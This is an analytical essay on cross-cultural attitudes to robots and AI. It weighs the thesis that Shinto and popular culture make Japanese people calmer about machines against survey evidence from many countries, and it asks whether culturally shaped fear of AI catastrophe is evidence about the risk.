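The religious argument begins with Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, in which mountains, trees and rocks can have a *kami*, or spirit. The writer Frederik Schodt, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2022), adds that samurai swords and carpenters' tools have "souls", so a robot presumably can too. Buddhism teaches that nothing, including a person, has a fixed self, which leaves less to separate people from machines. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) contrast these ideas with Judaism, Christianity and Islam, which forbid idols and reserve the creation of humans for God. They quote the robotics pioneer Makoto Nishimura, who wrote in 1928 that if humans are the children of nature, artificial humans are its grandchildren.

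Popular stories roughly fit the idea of a robot-friendly Japan. Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, a crime-fighting robot boy whose comics Osamu Tezuka began drawing in 1951, and later with Doraemon, a robot cat from the future who looks after a hapless schoolboy. Western audiences had Frankenstein's monster, the Terminator, and the rebellious artificial workers of Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". But Astro Boy's inventor builds him to replace a son and then rejects him, and MacDorman and colleagues see doubt in many Japanese robot stories about whether people and machines can live together ethically.

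The best-known academic version of the thesis is Kaplan's *Who is Afraid of the Humanoid?* (2004). Kaplan argued that Westerners use machines to explain themselves, for example by comparing the heart to a pump, and so feel diminished whenever a machine learns to do something that only people could do. He thought the Japanese separate the natural from the artificial less strictly, so they can treat building a humanlike machine as a way of studying nature. Kaplan worked at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, according to Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?*, and Sony made the robot dog Aibo. Geraci went further in *Spiritual robots* (2006), claiming that the Japanese enjoy having robots around partly because robots are also sacred in Shinto.

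Post-war industry gave people more practical reasons to like robots. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States, and companies that automated usually retrained workers instead of dismissing them. The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010) describes an economy ministry that expected robots to dominate world markets as Japanese cars once had, and a 2009 bestseller called *Robots Will Rescue Japan!* This explanation competes with the cultural one, because people anywhere might welcome machines that didn't put them out of work.

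### Doubts about the animism

In *Robot Companions*, Gygi disputes the religious argument. He writes that historians know very little about early Shinto, and that the picture of it as a gentle nature religion owes much to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s looking for the roots of a national identity. He thinks scholars who explain robots by ancient animism repeat the Japanese government's own branding of the country as a robot kingdom. Sabanovic (2010) likewise treats robot culture as something people keep reassembling. If they are right, the culture may be real but recent, and it could change quickly.

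Gygi discusses a robot Buddhist monk at a cemetery in Yokohama, which two other scholars had described as wearing Shinto robes and cited as evidence of a Shinto view of the world. The people behind it told a journalist that it never forgot an anniversary and that its services were free. Gygi also points out that Geraci undermines his own claim by reporting that Japanese factories held consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s but dropped them once robots were common.

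Japanese robot researchers told MacDorman and colleagues that Shinto animism explained their country's acceptance of robots, but none of them admitted to being an animist. The explanation could still be right, because a religion can shape the habits of people who no longer believe in it. But it is harder to test, since its supporters can't simply look for believers.

If the thesis holds for AI, Japanese people should fear AI less than people in similarly rich countries do, and feel warmer towards it, because Astro Boy and Doraemon are lovable as well as harmless. The gap should remain after researchers adjust for differences in how people tend to answer surveys. Within Japan, people who hold animist ideas or grew up with many friendly robot characters should be among the least afraid.

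### Questionnaires about robots

The first international comparisons surprised the researchers. For *Cultural differences in attitudes towards robots* (2005), Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues gave people from six countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. Americans were the least negative and Mexicans the most, and the Japanese were not especially positive.

Two years later, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) reported results from 467 people in seven countries, some of whom may also have been among the earlier respondents. Nomura had written the 14 statements in Japanese, and the team translated them into six other languages and checked the translations by translating them back into Japanese. The statements cover interacting with robots, robots' influence on society and robots that have emotions.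 About half the participants came from online communities of Aibo fans.

The overall averages combine fans and non-fans, and 60% of the Japanese were fans, compared with 38% of the Germans. The table that separates the two groups is mislabelled, but its 42 figures match the overall averages almost exactly once the rows and columns are in the right order. Among non-fans, the 54 Japanese were the third least negative of the seven nationalities about interacting with robots, and the fifth least negative about both robots' social influence and robots with emotions. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the Japanese are concerned about the impact of robots on society, but the figures support only the weaker claim that they are about average.

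MacDorman and colleagues tried to measure attitudes beyond those people report. They emailed random samples of academics at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 479 Americans and 237 Japanese took part. Besides filling in a questionnaire, participants took implicit association tests, in which they sorted pictures and words as quickly as possible with two keys. Someone who sorts faster when weapons share a key with robots than when they share one with humans probably associates weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. The table shows the results for men, since 95% of the Japanese participants were men.

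| Measure | Osaka | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Total experiences with robots | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| Preference for robots over people (−3 to 3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Warmth towards robots (−5 to 5) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Safety of robots (−5 to 5) | 0.02 | −0.51 |
| Test linking robots, rather than humans, with pleasant words | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Test linking robots, rather than humans, with weapons | 0.15 | 0.23 |

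On the questionnaire, the Japanese were warmer towards robots than the Americans, but only by about half a point on an eleven-point scale, and both groups clearly preferred people. The reaction tests matter more because participants cannot choose the middle of a scale. On these tests, the gap in pleasantness disappeared, but a small gap in the association with weapons remained. MacDorman and colleagues suggest that Americans may link robots with weapons because so much American robotics money has gone into defence. They also warn that such tests pick up associations people have absorbed from their culture without sharing them. This is not much of a problem when testing a claim about culture, but the tests still found very little difference between the groups. The participants were academics, who may differ from their compatriots.

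The best survey evidence for the thesis comes from a comparison with Britain. In early 2014, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn surveyed 100 people online in each country, half in their twenties and half in their fifties, for *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*. They used their "Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire", which builds on Kaplan's argument, to measure attitudes toward humanoid robots. British respondents were clearly more negative, for instance about robots taking jobs or making people lazier. Nationality accounted for about 11% of the variation in these answers.

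The same questionnaire also measured what Nomura and colleagues call root anxiety, with statements such as that developing humanoid robots is blasphemous. If religion explained the difference between the countries, the gap should have been largest here, but the British and Japanese scores did not differ significantly. Religious commitment did not correlate with any of the scores either. That result is weaker, because the only question about religion was whether it had nothing to do with the respondent, and many Japanese people who visit shrines would say that it has nothing to do with them.

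Differences in how people answer questionnaires may also have affected the comparison. Among Japanese people in their twenties, those who agreed with hopeful statements about robots also tended to agree with worried ones, with a correlation of 0.38. Among British people in their fifties the correlation was −0.40, as one would expect if hope and worry were opposites. In another survey with this questionnaire, Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn (*The Frankenstein syndrome questionnaire*) found that its parts were related less systematically in Japan than in a Western sample. A score may therefore not mean quite the same thing in both places.

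### Humanlike robots

*Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) reports three online experiments with Americans and Japanese people. In the first, 250 Americans and 143 Japanese people each saw one of three home robots. Contrary to the broad form of the thesis, Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with the two robots that looked least human. But the Americans were much less comfortable with Nadine, a robot with humanlike skin and hair, than with the other two, while the Japanese rated all three about the same.

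The second experiment had 200 American participants and 193 Japanese participants, who answered in Japanese. Some saw Kuri, a small robot that looks only slightly human, and some saw Nadine. The rest saw a photograph of the woman who designed Nadine in her own likeness, labelled either as a human or as a robot. The table gives average comfort on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Picture | Japan | United States |
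|---|---|---|
| Woman, labelled as a human | 7.42 | 8.35 |
| Kuri | 6.97 | 6.77 |
| The same woman, labelled as a robot | 5.68 | 4.61 |
| Nadine | 5.19 | 3.34 |

The Japanese figures cover a narrower range and are closer to 5, as they would be if Japanese participants simply preferred the middle of the scale. That preference can't explain everything, though, because it would pull answers towards 5 but not past it, and the "perfect" robot scored above 5 in Japan and below 5 in the United States. The third experiment, with about 200 people from each country, gives better evidence of a real difference. When Castelo and Sarvary described a robot as able to understand and express emotions, American comfort fell from 6.78 to 5.86 and Japanese comfort rose from 5.02 to 5.64. The Japanese rise was only borderline significant, but a preference for the middle would not make comfort move in opposite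 directions in the two countries.

Castelo and Sarvary attribute the difference to animism. On a 0-to-10 scale of whether robots have a soul, Japanese participants averaged 2.93 and Americans 0.71. The Japanese average was still well below the midpoint, and a tendency to choose answers near the middle of the scale would raise an average near zero. The stronger evidence is that people who saw robots as more lifelike were also more comfortable with an emotional robot, especially in Japan. Friendly media coverage is a less likely cause, because in the second experiment Japanese participants reported seeing robots in the news less often than Americans did.

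These results support a narrow version of the thesis, that Japanese people mind less when a robot looks or acts human. That has little to do with catastrophe, because an AI system could escape human control without looking human, and people who warn of extinction worry about an AI's abilities and goals rather than its appearance.

### From robots to AI

Persson and Koga tested the cultural explanation on AI itself by comparing people in Sweden and Japan. They expected attitudes to AI to vary with animist beliefs and with how popular culture portrays AI, but found no clear correlation with either. Worry about unemployment, familiarity with AI and views on privacy were related to attitudes in similar ways in both countries. The study was exploratory and may have missed a weak effect, but it is the most direct test of whether animists are calmer about AI.

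Japanese people also seem more comfortable with some uses of AI than others. Lab Manager's *A New Way to See How People Feel about Artificial Intelligence* reports on a comparison of Japan, Germany and the United States. Germans and Americans tended to be more concerned about AI in entertainment, while the Japanese tended to be more concerned about AI that fights crime, even though Japan's most famous robot hero is a crime fighter.

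Germany is a useful comparison for the larger surveys too. Like Japan, it is rich, has a large robot industry and gets most of its news in its own language, but it isn't usually described as having a robot-friendly religion. The first four rows of the table come from Poushter and colleagues, the fifth from GlobeScan and the last two from the Ipsos AI Monitor.

| Answer | Japan | Germany | United States |
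|---|---|---|---|
| Heard or read a lot about AI, 2025 | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited, 2025 | 28% | 29% | 50% |
| Equally concerned and excited, 2025 | 55% | 53% | 38% |
| More excited than concerned, 2025 | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| Dangers of AI "very serious", Generation Z, 2025 | 12% | 24% | 40% |
| AI products make me nervous, late 2021 | 20% | 37% | 52% |
| AI products make me nervous, spring 2026 | 31% | 41% | 64% |

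When asked to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement, Japanese and German respondents differed by at most two percentage points on every answer, and both were much less concerned than Americans. Shinto and Astro Boy can't explain the low concern in Germany, so they may not be needed to explain it in Japan. The simplest reading is that Americans are unusually concerned.

Japan's figures are lower than Germany's only on questions where people judged a single statement or problem, and answering habits may lower the Japanese figures on those questions. Stanford HAI reports that Japan has some of the lowest agreement with all eight Ipsos statements about AI, favourable or not. The 31% of people in Japan who are nervous about AI therefore can't be compared directly with Germany's 41%.

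Habits of answering surveys explain the Japanese result in GlobeScan's survey less well. The survey offered four answers with no midpoint, and in the 1995 study of secondary school students, the Japanese chose the ends of a scale about 87% as often as the Americans. If young people still answer that way, a habit of avoiding strong answers would lower the American figure from 40% to about 35%, still far above Japan's 12%. So young Japanese people probably do consider the dangers of AI less serious than young Americans do. But the figure was also 12% in Thailand and 13% in Italy and China, and a thesis about Japan can't explain why young Italians answered much the same way.

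### Other reasons for Japanese calm

Indifference or uncertainty fits these figures more easily than affection for machines does. In Pew's 2025 survey, 16% of people in Japan were mainly excited about AI, which matched the median of the 25 countries and was below South Korea's 22%. In Public First's survey of 15 countries, Japan came between the extremes on whether AI would make society better or worse. A public that loves intelligent machines should be more positive than that. People who don't know what AI will do have little reason to choose a strong answer either way.

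The habit of choosing the middle answer on surveys explains less of Japan's apparent calm about AI than is often assumed. If it hid a lot of fear, dropping the middle answers to Pew's question should reveal that fear, but the Japanese still look similar to the Germans and calmer than the Americans.

Japanese readers may have seen few warnings about extinction, which would fit the exposure explanation. Unfamiliarity with AI can't explain why the Japanese are calm, since 53% of adults there had heard or read a lot about it, the highest share in any of the 25 countries. Among those under 35, the share was 77%. But what they heard may have been mostly about chatbots and office software.

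Ipsos' figures over time are consistent with explanations based on exposure and on culture. Nervousness in Japan rose by 11 points between late 2021 and spring 2026, so Japanese culture did not keep people from becoming more worried. But it rose by 12 points in the United States over the same period, so the gap between the two countries stayed at about 32 or 33 points. A lasting gap fits the cultural explanation, though a lasting reluctance among Japanese respondents to agree with statements would also produce one.

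Japan's labour shortage explains attitudes to robots better than attitudes to AI. The country has an ageing population, a low birth rate and a long-standing reluctance to bring in foreign workers, and its government has promoted robots to fill gaps in care for the elderly. Someone who expects a shortage of nurses has good reason to welcome a machine that can lift patients. By the same reasoning, one would expect Japanese workers not to fear losing their jobs to AI.

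Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* reports that surveys find Japanese workers very anxious about being replaced by AI, even as more of them use AI tools at work. Younger workers, who have longer careers ahead of them, and people without standard contracts are more anxious. It adds that the Japanese are more pessimistic about the economic future than people in other Asian countries. Perhaps robots threaten factory and care jobs that employers struggle to fill, while chatbots threaten office jobs that people want to keep. If so, decades of goodwill towards robots may do little to reassure people about AI. Neither that goodwill nor the fear of being replaced shows how many Japanese people think AI could end humanity.

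## Cultural values and what national differences say about the risk

Researchers can't tell from Japan alone whether culture shapes fear of AI, because Japan differs from other rich countries in too many ways. With twenty countries, they can check whether fear varies with measured values such as religiosity or individualism. If it does, a harder question is whether fear or calm that comes from culture is a worse guide to the danger.

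### How much of the variation lies between countries

For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people online in each country, matching each sample to the population by age and gender. Participants watched a one-minute video about AI and then rated, from 0 to 100, how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. The ranking of jobs was similar across countries, with AI judges the most or second most feared in all 20 and AI journalists the least or second least feared in 17.

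To see whether chance could produce such gaps, Dong and colleagues built 20 imaginary countries, each with 500 answers drawn at random from the whole pool. The averages of the imaginary countries had a variance of 1.0 to 4.2, depending on the occupation, compared with 13.2 to 37.1 for the real ones. Chance doesn't explain the national differences, though translation or the make-up of the panels still might.

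These variances also give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement about AI is between countries. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a variance of 900. Averages of 500 random answers should then have a variance of 900/500 = 1.8, which is within the range for the imaginary countries. On that assumption, only about 1% to 4% of the variation in fear is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country.

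The share of variation that lies between countries is about as small for questions closer to catastrophe. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, the study of attitudes to military AI, Ipsos put two such statements to 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries in early 2026, one on losing control and one on existential threats. The averages and standard deviations imply that the share is about 5% for losing control and about 4% for existential threats.

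Even if only 4% of the variation in worry lies between countries, headlines can report a large gap. Two countries, one somewhat above the average and one somewhat below, could easily be 0.4 standard deviations apart. If a pollster's cut-off fell halfway between them, 58% of people in one country and 42% in the other would count as worried.

### Losing control and human survival

Respondents in the nine countries rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two of the statements were that people risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over decisions, and that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity. The risk scale in the table averages the ratings for these two and for statements about unemployment and voter manipulation. The benefits scale averages the ratings for four hopeful statements.

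| Country | Losing control | Existential threats | Risk scale | Benefits scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.31 | 5.65 | 5.43 | 4.25 |
| Britain | 5.34 | 5.60 | 5.39 | 4.37 |
| United States | 5.27 | 5.59 | 5.30 | 4.55 |
| Finland | 4.74 | 5.54 | 5.07 | 4.11 |
| Spain | 5.19 | 5.40 | 5.28 | 4.69 |
| Taiwan | 5.11 | 5.33 | 5.12 | 5.00 |
| Germany | 5.05 | 5.03 | 4.91 | 4.25 |
| China | 4.20 | 4.89 | 4.56 | 5.24 |
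| Italy | 5.12 | 4.85 | 4.99 | 4.45 |

The average on existential threats was above 4, the neutral point, in all nine countries. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because "unchecked" and "could" make the statement easy to accept, and an existential threat need not end in extinction. Still, the nine publics differ in how strongly they agree, and none rejects the idea on average.

The French were already about as worried as the Americans more than six months before Public First found the same thing in September 2026, so the September result for France can't be due only to that week's news.

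Germany's low figure is probably due partly to the question's wording. The researchers wrote the questionnaire in German, and the German wording is that unchecked development *will* be an existential threat (*wird*), while the English is that it *could* pose one. Germans were 0.22 points below Americans on losing control, where the wordings match, and 0.56 below on existential threats.

China had the lowest average on losing control, by more than half a point, but was level with Italy on existential threats. The gap on control may have a cultural cause. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Chinese people thought it less important than European Americans did to control AI, and more important to connect with it. The statement about losing control also concerns who makes decisions in daily life, so someone could reject it and still worry about a machine that nobody can switch off.

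Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *AI Perceptions Across Cultures*, found a similar pattern in a very small survey of 52 Germans and 60 Chinese people, recruited through the researchers' own social networks. Each participant rated the likelihood of 15 statements, from a list of 71, about what AI would do within ten years. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The Germans thought it more likely that humans would no longer be able to control AI (0, against −37 for the Chinese). Both groups on average thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity, but the Germans thought it less likely (−54, against −19 for the Chinese).

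Both gaps could be chance, since only about a dozen people from each country rated each statement, giving a margin of error of roughly 50 points. Participants also seem to have misread some questions. The Germans rated the personal risk from the destruction of humanity below neutral (−21), but rated the risk from an AI that increases social justice at +83.

The averages over all 71 statements are more reliable. The Chinese and German groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the developments were, but the Chinese viewed them more favorably, with an average value of 20 compared with −12 among the Germans. Brauner and colleagues note that Sindermann's earlier comparison of the two countries also found more acceptance of AI in China but no difference in fear. This evidence suggests that Chinese and German opinion differ more on the hopes for AI than on the worst case.

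### Why a country is not a culture

Researchers often give each country its own baseline in a regression, as Lundgren and Tallberg did. Differences between these baselines don't reflect culture alone. They also include the effects of the government, the newspapers, the translation of the questionnaire and the way the panel company recruits. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they used country of origin as a pragmatic proxy for culture.

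To test whether culture explains national differences, researchers have to measure it, add it to the model and see whether the country term shrinks. *Beyond Killer Robots* applies this procedure to support for military AI. The variance between countries fell by 48% once the model included people's age, gender, education and views on AI's benefits and risks, the use of force and world politics. Publics differ partly because they contain different proportions of hawks and AI optimists. This finding reveals little about deep values, since a country's optimism about AI needs explaining just as much as its support for military AI does. The remaining variance could come from culture or from anything else in the country term.

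The correlations in the 20-country study come closest to a direct test of values. Dong and colleagues compared each country's average fear of AI with its GDP, rule of law, religiosity and level of AI development. They also compared it with cultural looseness (how far a society tolerates people who break its norms), relational mobility (how easily people form new relationships and leave old ones) and five of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. None of these measures was significantly correlated with fear of AI in any of the six occupations.

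This counts against simple versions of both the cultural and income explanations, but it isn't decisive. With 20 countries, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so a study of this size would often miss a moderate one. The researchers also tested the indices one at a time, which can't show how much values explain once income and AI use are held constant. And fear of an AI judge is very different from fear of extinction.

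A narrower idea of culture, what people expect of a judge or a doctor, had more success. Participants rated how much of each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, a good holder of each job should have, and how much of each AI could ever have. For each trait on which AI met the requirement, fear was about one point lower. This explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual answers but 40% of the variation in the averages for each job in each country, or about 15% after allowing for differences between the jobs. In China, Japan and Turkey the link was not in the expected direction.

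This finding probably doesn't carry over to catastrophe, where the logic may even reverse. A more capable system should reassure someone who fears that an AI judge will be too stupid or too cold, but alarm someone who fears that AI will escape human control.

Taiwan shares much of its religious and Confucian tradition with mainland China, as well as a written language, though in a different character set. If that tradition made people calm about AI, people in both places should give similar answers. They do on AI's benefits, where their averages were the two highest of the nine. But on losing control, Taiwan's average was 0.9 points above mainland China's and almost the same as Italy's. Taiwan and mainland China have sharply different governments and press, which are better candidates than shared tradition for explaining the gap in fear, although fear of expressing doubts may also lower the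 Chinese figure.

### From variation to contingency

People sometimes move from national differences to a conclusion about the danger itself. If Americans fear AI because they grew up with films about killer robots, why should anyone else take the fear seriously? Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. People in some countries fear an AI catastrophe more than people in others.
2. Culture causes the difference.
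3. A belief that people hold because of their culture does not track the truth. They would hold it whether or not it was true.
4. So the fear, or the calm, deserves less trust.

Fear of AI catastrophe differs across countries, but the surveys mix differences in how likely people think a given claim is, how much the issue is on their minds, and how they express the same opinion. The German word *wird* may have caused a difference of the last kind.

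Differences between countries support the argument only if they are differences in belief. A film about an asteroid may get a whole country talking about asteroids without changing anyone's estimate of the odds of an impact, and the film's influence on the talk would be no evidence about the asteroids themselves. British respondents were about half as likely to name AI as a cause of extinction when they had no list to choose from, so a good deal of measured fear depends on whether the question brings AI to mind. If countries differ mainly in how readily people think of AI, then culture affects their attention to the risk more than their estimate of it.

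Countries can reasonably differ in how much they fear losing jobs to AI, since one may lose jobs while another gains them. But human extinction would affect every country, so if Americans and Chinese people really assign it different probabilities, at least one group's estimate is wrong, though the polls don't show which is closer to the truth.

The weakest premise, on the evidence so far, is that culture causes the difference. Measured values didn't predict fear in the 20-country study, Taiwan and China differ despite their common tradition, and Japan, the best-known test case, resembles Germany on Pew's question. Culture surely contributes something, since everyone grows up with stories about machines, but that isn't enough to support the argument. If culture explained a fifth of a gap between two countries, and news, wording and politics explained the rest, even a perfect case against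 culturally caused beliefs would apply only to that fifth.

Many beliefs that people get from their culture are true, though some aren't. Nearly everyone who believes that germs cause disease learned it from their culture, and would have blamed bad air if born in the fourteenth century. The belief is still true, and it entered the culture through people who had looked through microscopes. So whether a cultural belief is likely to be true depends on how the culture got it. American fear of AI might come from films, from researchers who have studied how AI systems behave, or from both, and a poll can't separate these sources.

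Suppose, though, that culture alone sets how much a public fears AI. What should a person who learns this conclude? Probability theory gives a definite answer:

odds after the poll = odds before × (chance of this poll result if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger is not real)

If fear doesn't respond to the danger at all, it is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so it shouldn't change the odds. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) on other evidence should keep it there. If public fear were twice as likely in a world where the danger is real as in one where it isn't, she should move to odds of 2 to 19, or about 10%. Learning that the fear has a cultural source should lower her estimate only if she had earlier raised it because so many people were afraid, and then only to what the other evidence supports.

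A better version of the argument appeals to disagreement instead of causes. If equally well-informed people in another country, reasoning independently, reached a different conclusion, that would be a reason for less confidence. Large parts of the public don't meet that condition, since about a third of Indian adults told Pew they had heard nothing about AI. Researchers come closer to meeting it, and those educated in Asia gave a median estimate of the risk no lower than those educated in North America.

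### The same argument against calm

If cultural influences make fear of AI less trustworthy as evidence of risk, they make low concern less trustworthy too. If an American's fear deserves less trust because it comes from *The Terminator*, so does a Japanese person's calm if it comes from *Astro Boy*. If Chinese respondents are calm because they trust the state to handle any danger, their answers are evidence about the state's reputation but very little evidence about AI.

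Calm about AI may be just the absence of a belief in people who have never considered the risk, which would leave nothing to discredit. But the 64% of Beijing students who disagreed that AI could threaten the human race took a position. Another defense of calm is that the burden of proof is on whoever predicts something that has never happened. That may be right, but the argument rests on the historical record, so differences in fear between countries make it no stronger or weaker.

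People who explain away national attitudes to AI usually do so only for the attitude they already doubt. A critic of AI companies might attribute American fear to marketing, and a campaigner against extinction might attribute Chinese optimism to censorship, without either looking for similar causes behind the other country's attitude. Both explanations could be correct, in which case neither public's attitude would be much evidence about the risk.

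### Climate change

Countries can disagree widely about a danger that is real, as they do about climate change. In spring 2018, Pew Research Center asked people in 26 countries whether climate change was a major threat to their own country. The share who said it was a major threat was 90% in Greece, 86% in South Korea, 83% in France, 59% in the United States, 41% in Nigeria and 38% in Israel. Scientists in all these countries had the same temperature records, yet public opinion differed by up to 52 points, five times the range in Public First's poll on AI destroying humanity.

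Some of the range could reflect real differences in exposure, since the question was about each person's own country. But Nigeria is hotter than France and has less money to adapt, so on that basis Nigerians should have been more worried. Schooling, news coverage and party politics are more plausible reasons. It would have been a serious mistake to conclude from the range that climate change was just a Greek or Korean preoccupation.

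The comparison also undermines the idea that some cultures are simply more fearful than others. South Koreans were among the most worried about climate change but, in Pew's 2025 survey, the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Americans ranked below the middle on climate and tied for the most concerned about AI. If people in some countries simply tended to worry more, or to choose stronger answers, each country would have ranked similarly on both issues.

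But the comparison with climate change can't show that fear of AI is justified, because publics also differ widely over dangers that don't exist, such as witchcraft. Physics and more than a century of measurements show that climate change is a real danger, and there is no comparable evidence about extinction by AI. Researchers who know the field well give probabilities from near zero to well above 10%, and polls of the public don't support either side.

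### A rich-country preoccupation?

Critics who call extinction a worry for rich countries don't need to show that the fear is false to make their best case. Most of the prominent warnings come from people in a few wealthy cities, many of whom work for the companies that build the systems. Those companies could gain from rules that keep out smaller competitors. A possible catastrophe decades away also competes for the attention of governments and charities with urgent needs, such as those of a parent in Lagos whose child may die of malaria this year.

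The critics can also argue that someone with a comfortable life has a lot to lose if AI goes wrong and less to gain if it goes well. For someone without a doctor or a decent school, an AI that is a fair substitute for both may be worth a risk that a Swede would refuse. A pause negotiated mostly by rich governments would then impose rich people's caution on people who were never asked, and who would bear much of the harm from delayed treatment and teaching.

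The polls only partly support the claim that fear of AI catastrophe is a rich-country concern. In the 2023 Halifax survey, Indonesians on Ipsos' mostly urban panel were far more worried than Swedes about runaway AI defence systems. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people in low-income countries were about as likely as Americans to expect mostly harm from AI, though the question did not mention extinction.

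The argument about gambling also creates a problem for the critics. Roughly five in six people live outside high-income countries, so they would make up most of the dead in a human extinction. If their consent matters for a pause, it matters at least as much for continuing to build the systems, and the laboratories in California have not asked for it either.

The remaining dispute is about priorities and costs. A Nigerian can, without contradiction, agree that the risk is real, rank it below malaria and object to paying for someone else's precautions. The official Chinese response of September 2026, which took loss of control seriously but rejected Anthropic's slowdown, was partly a disagreement of this kind.
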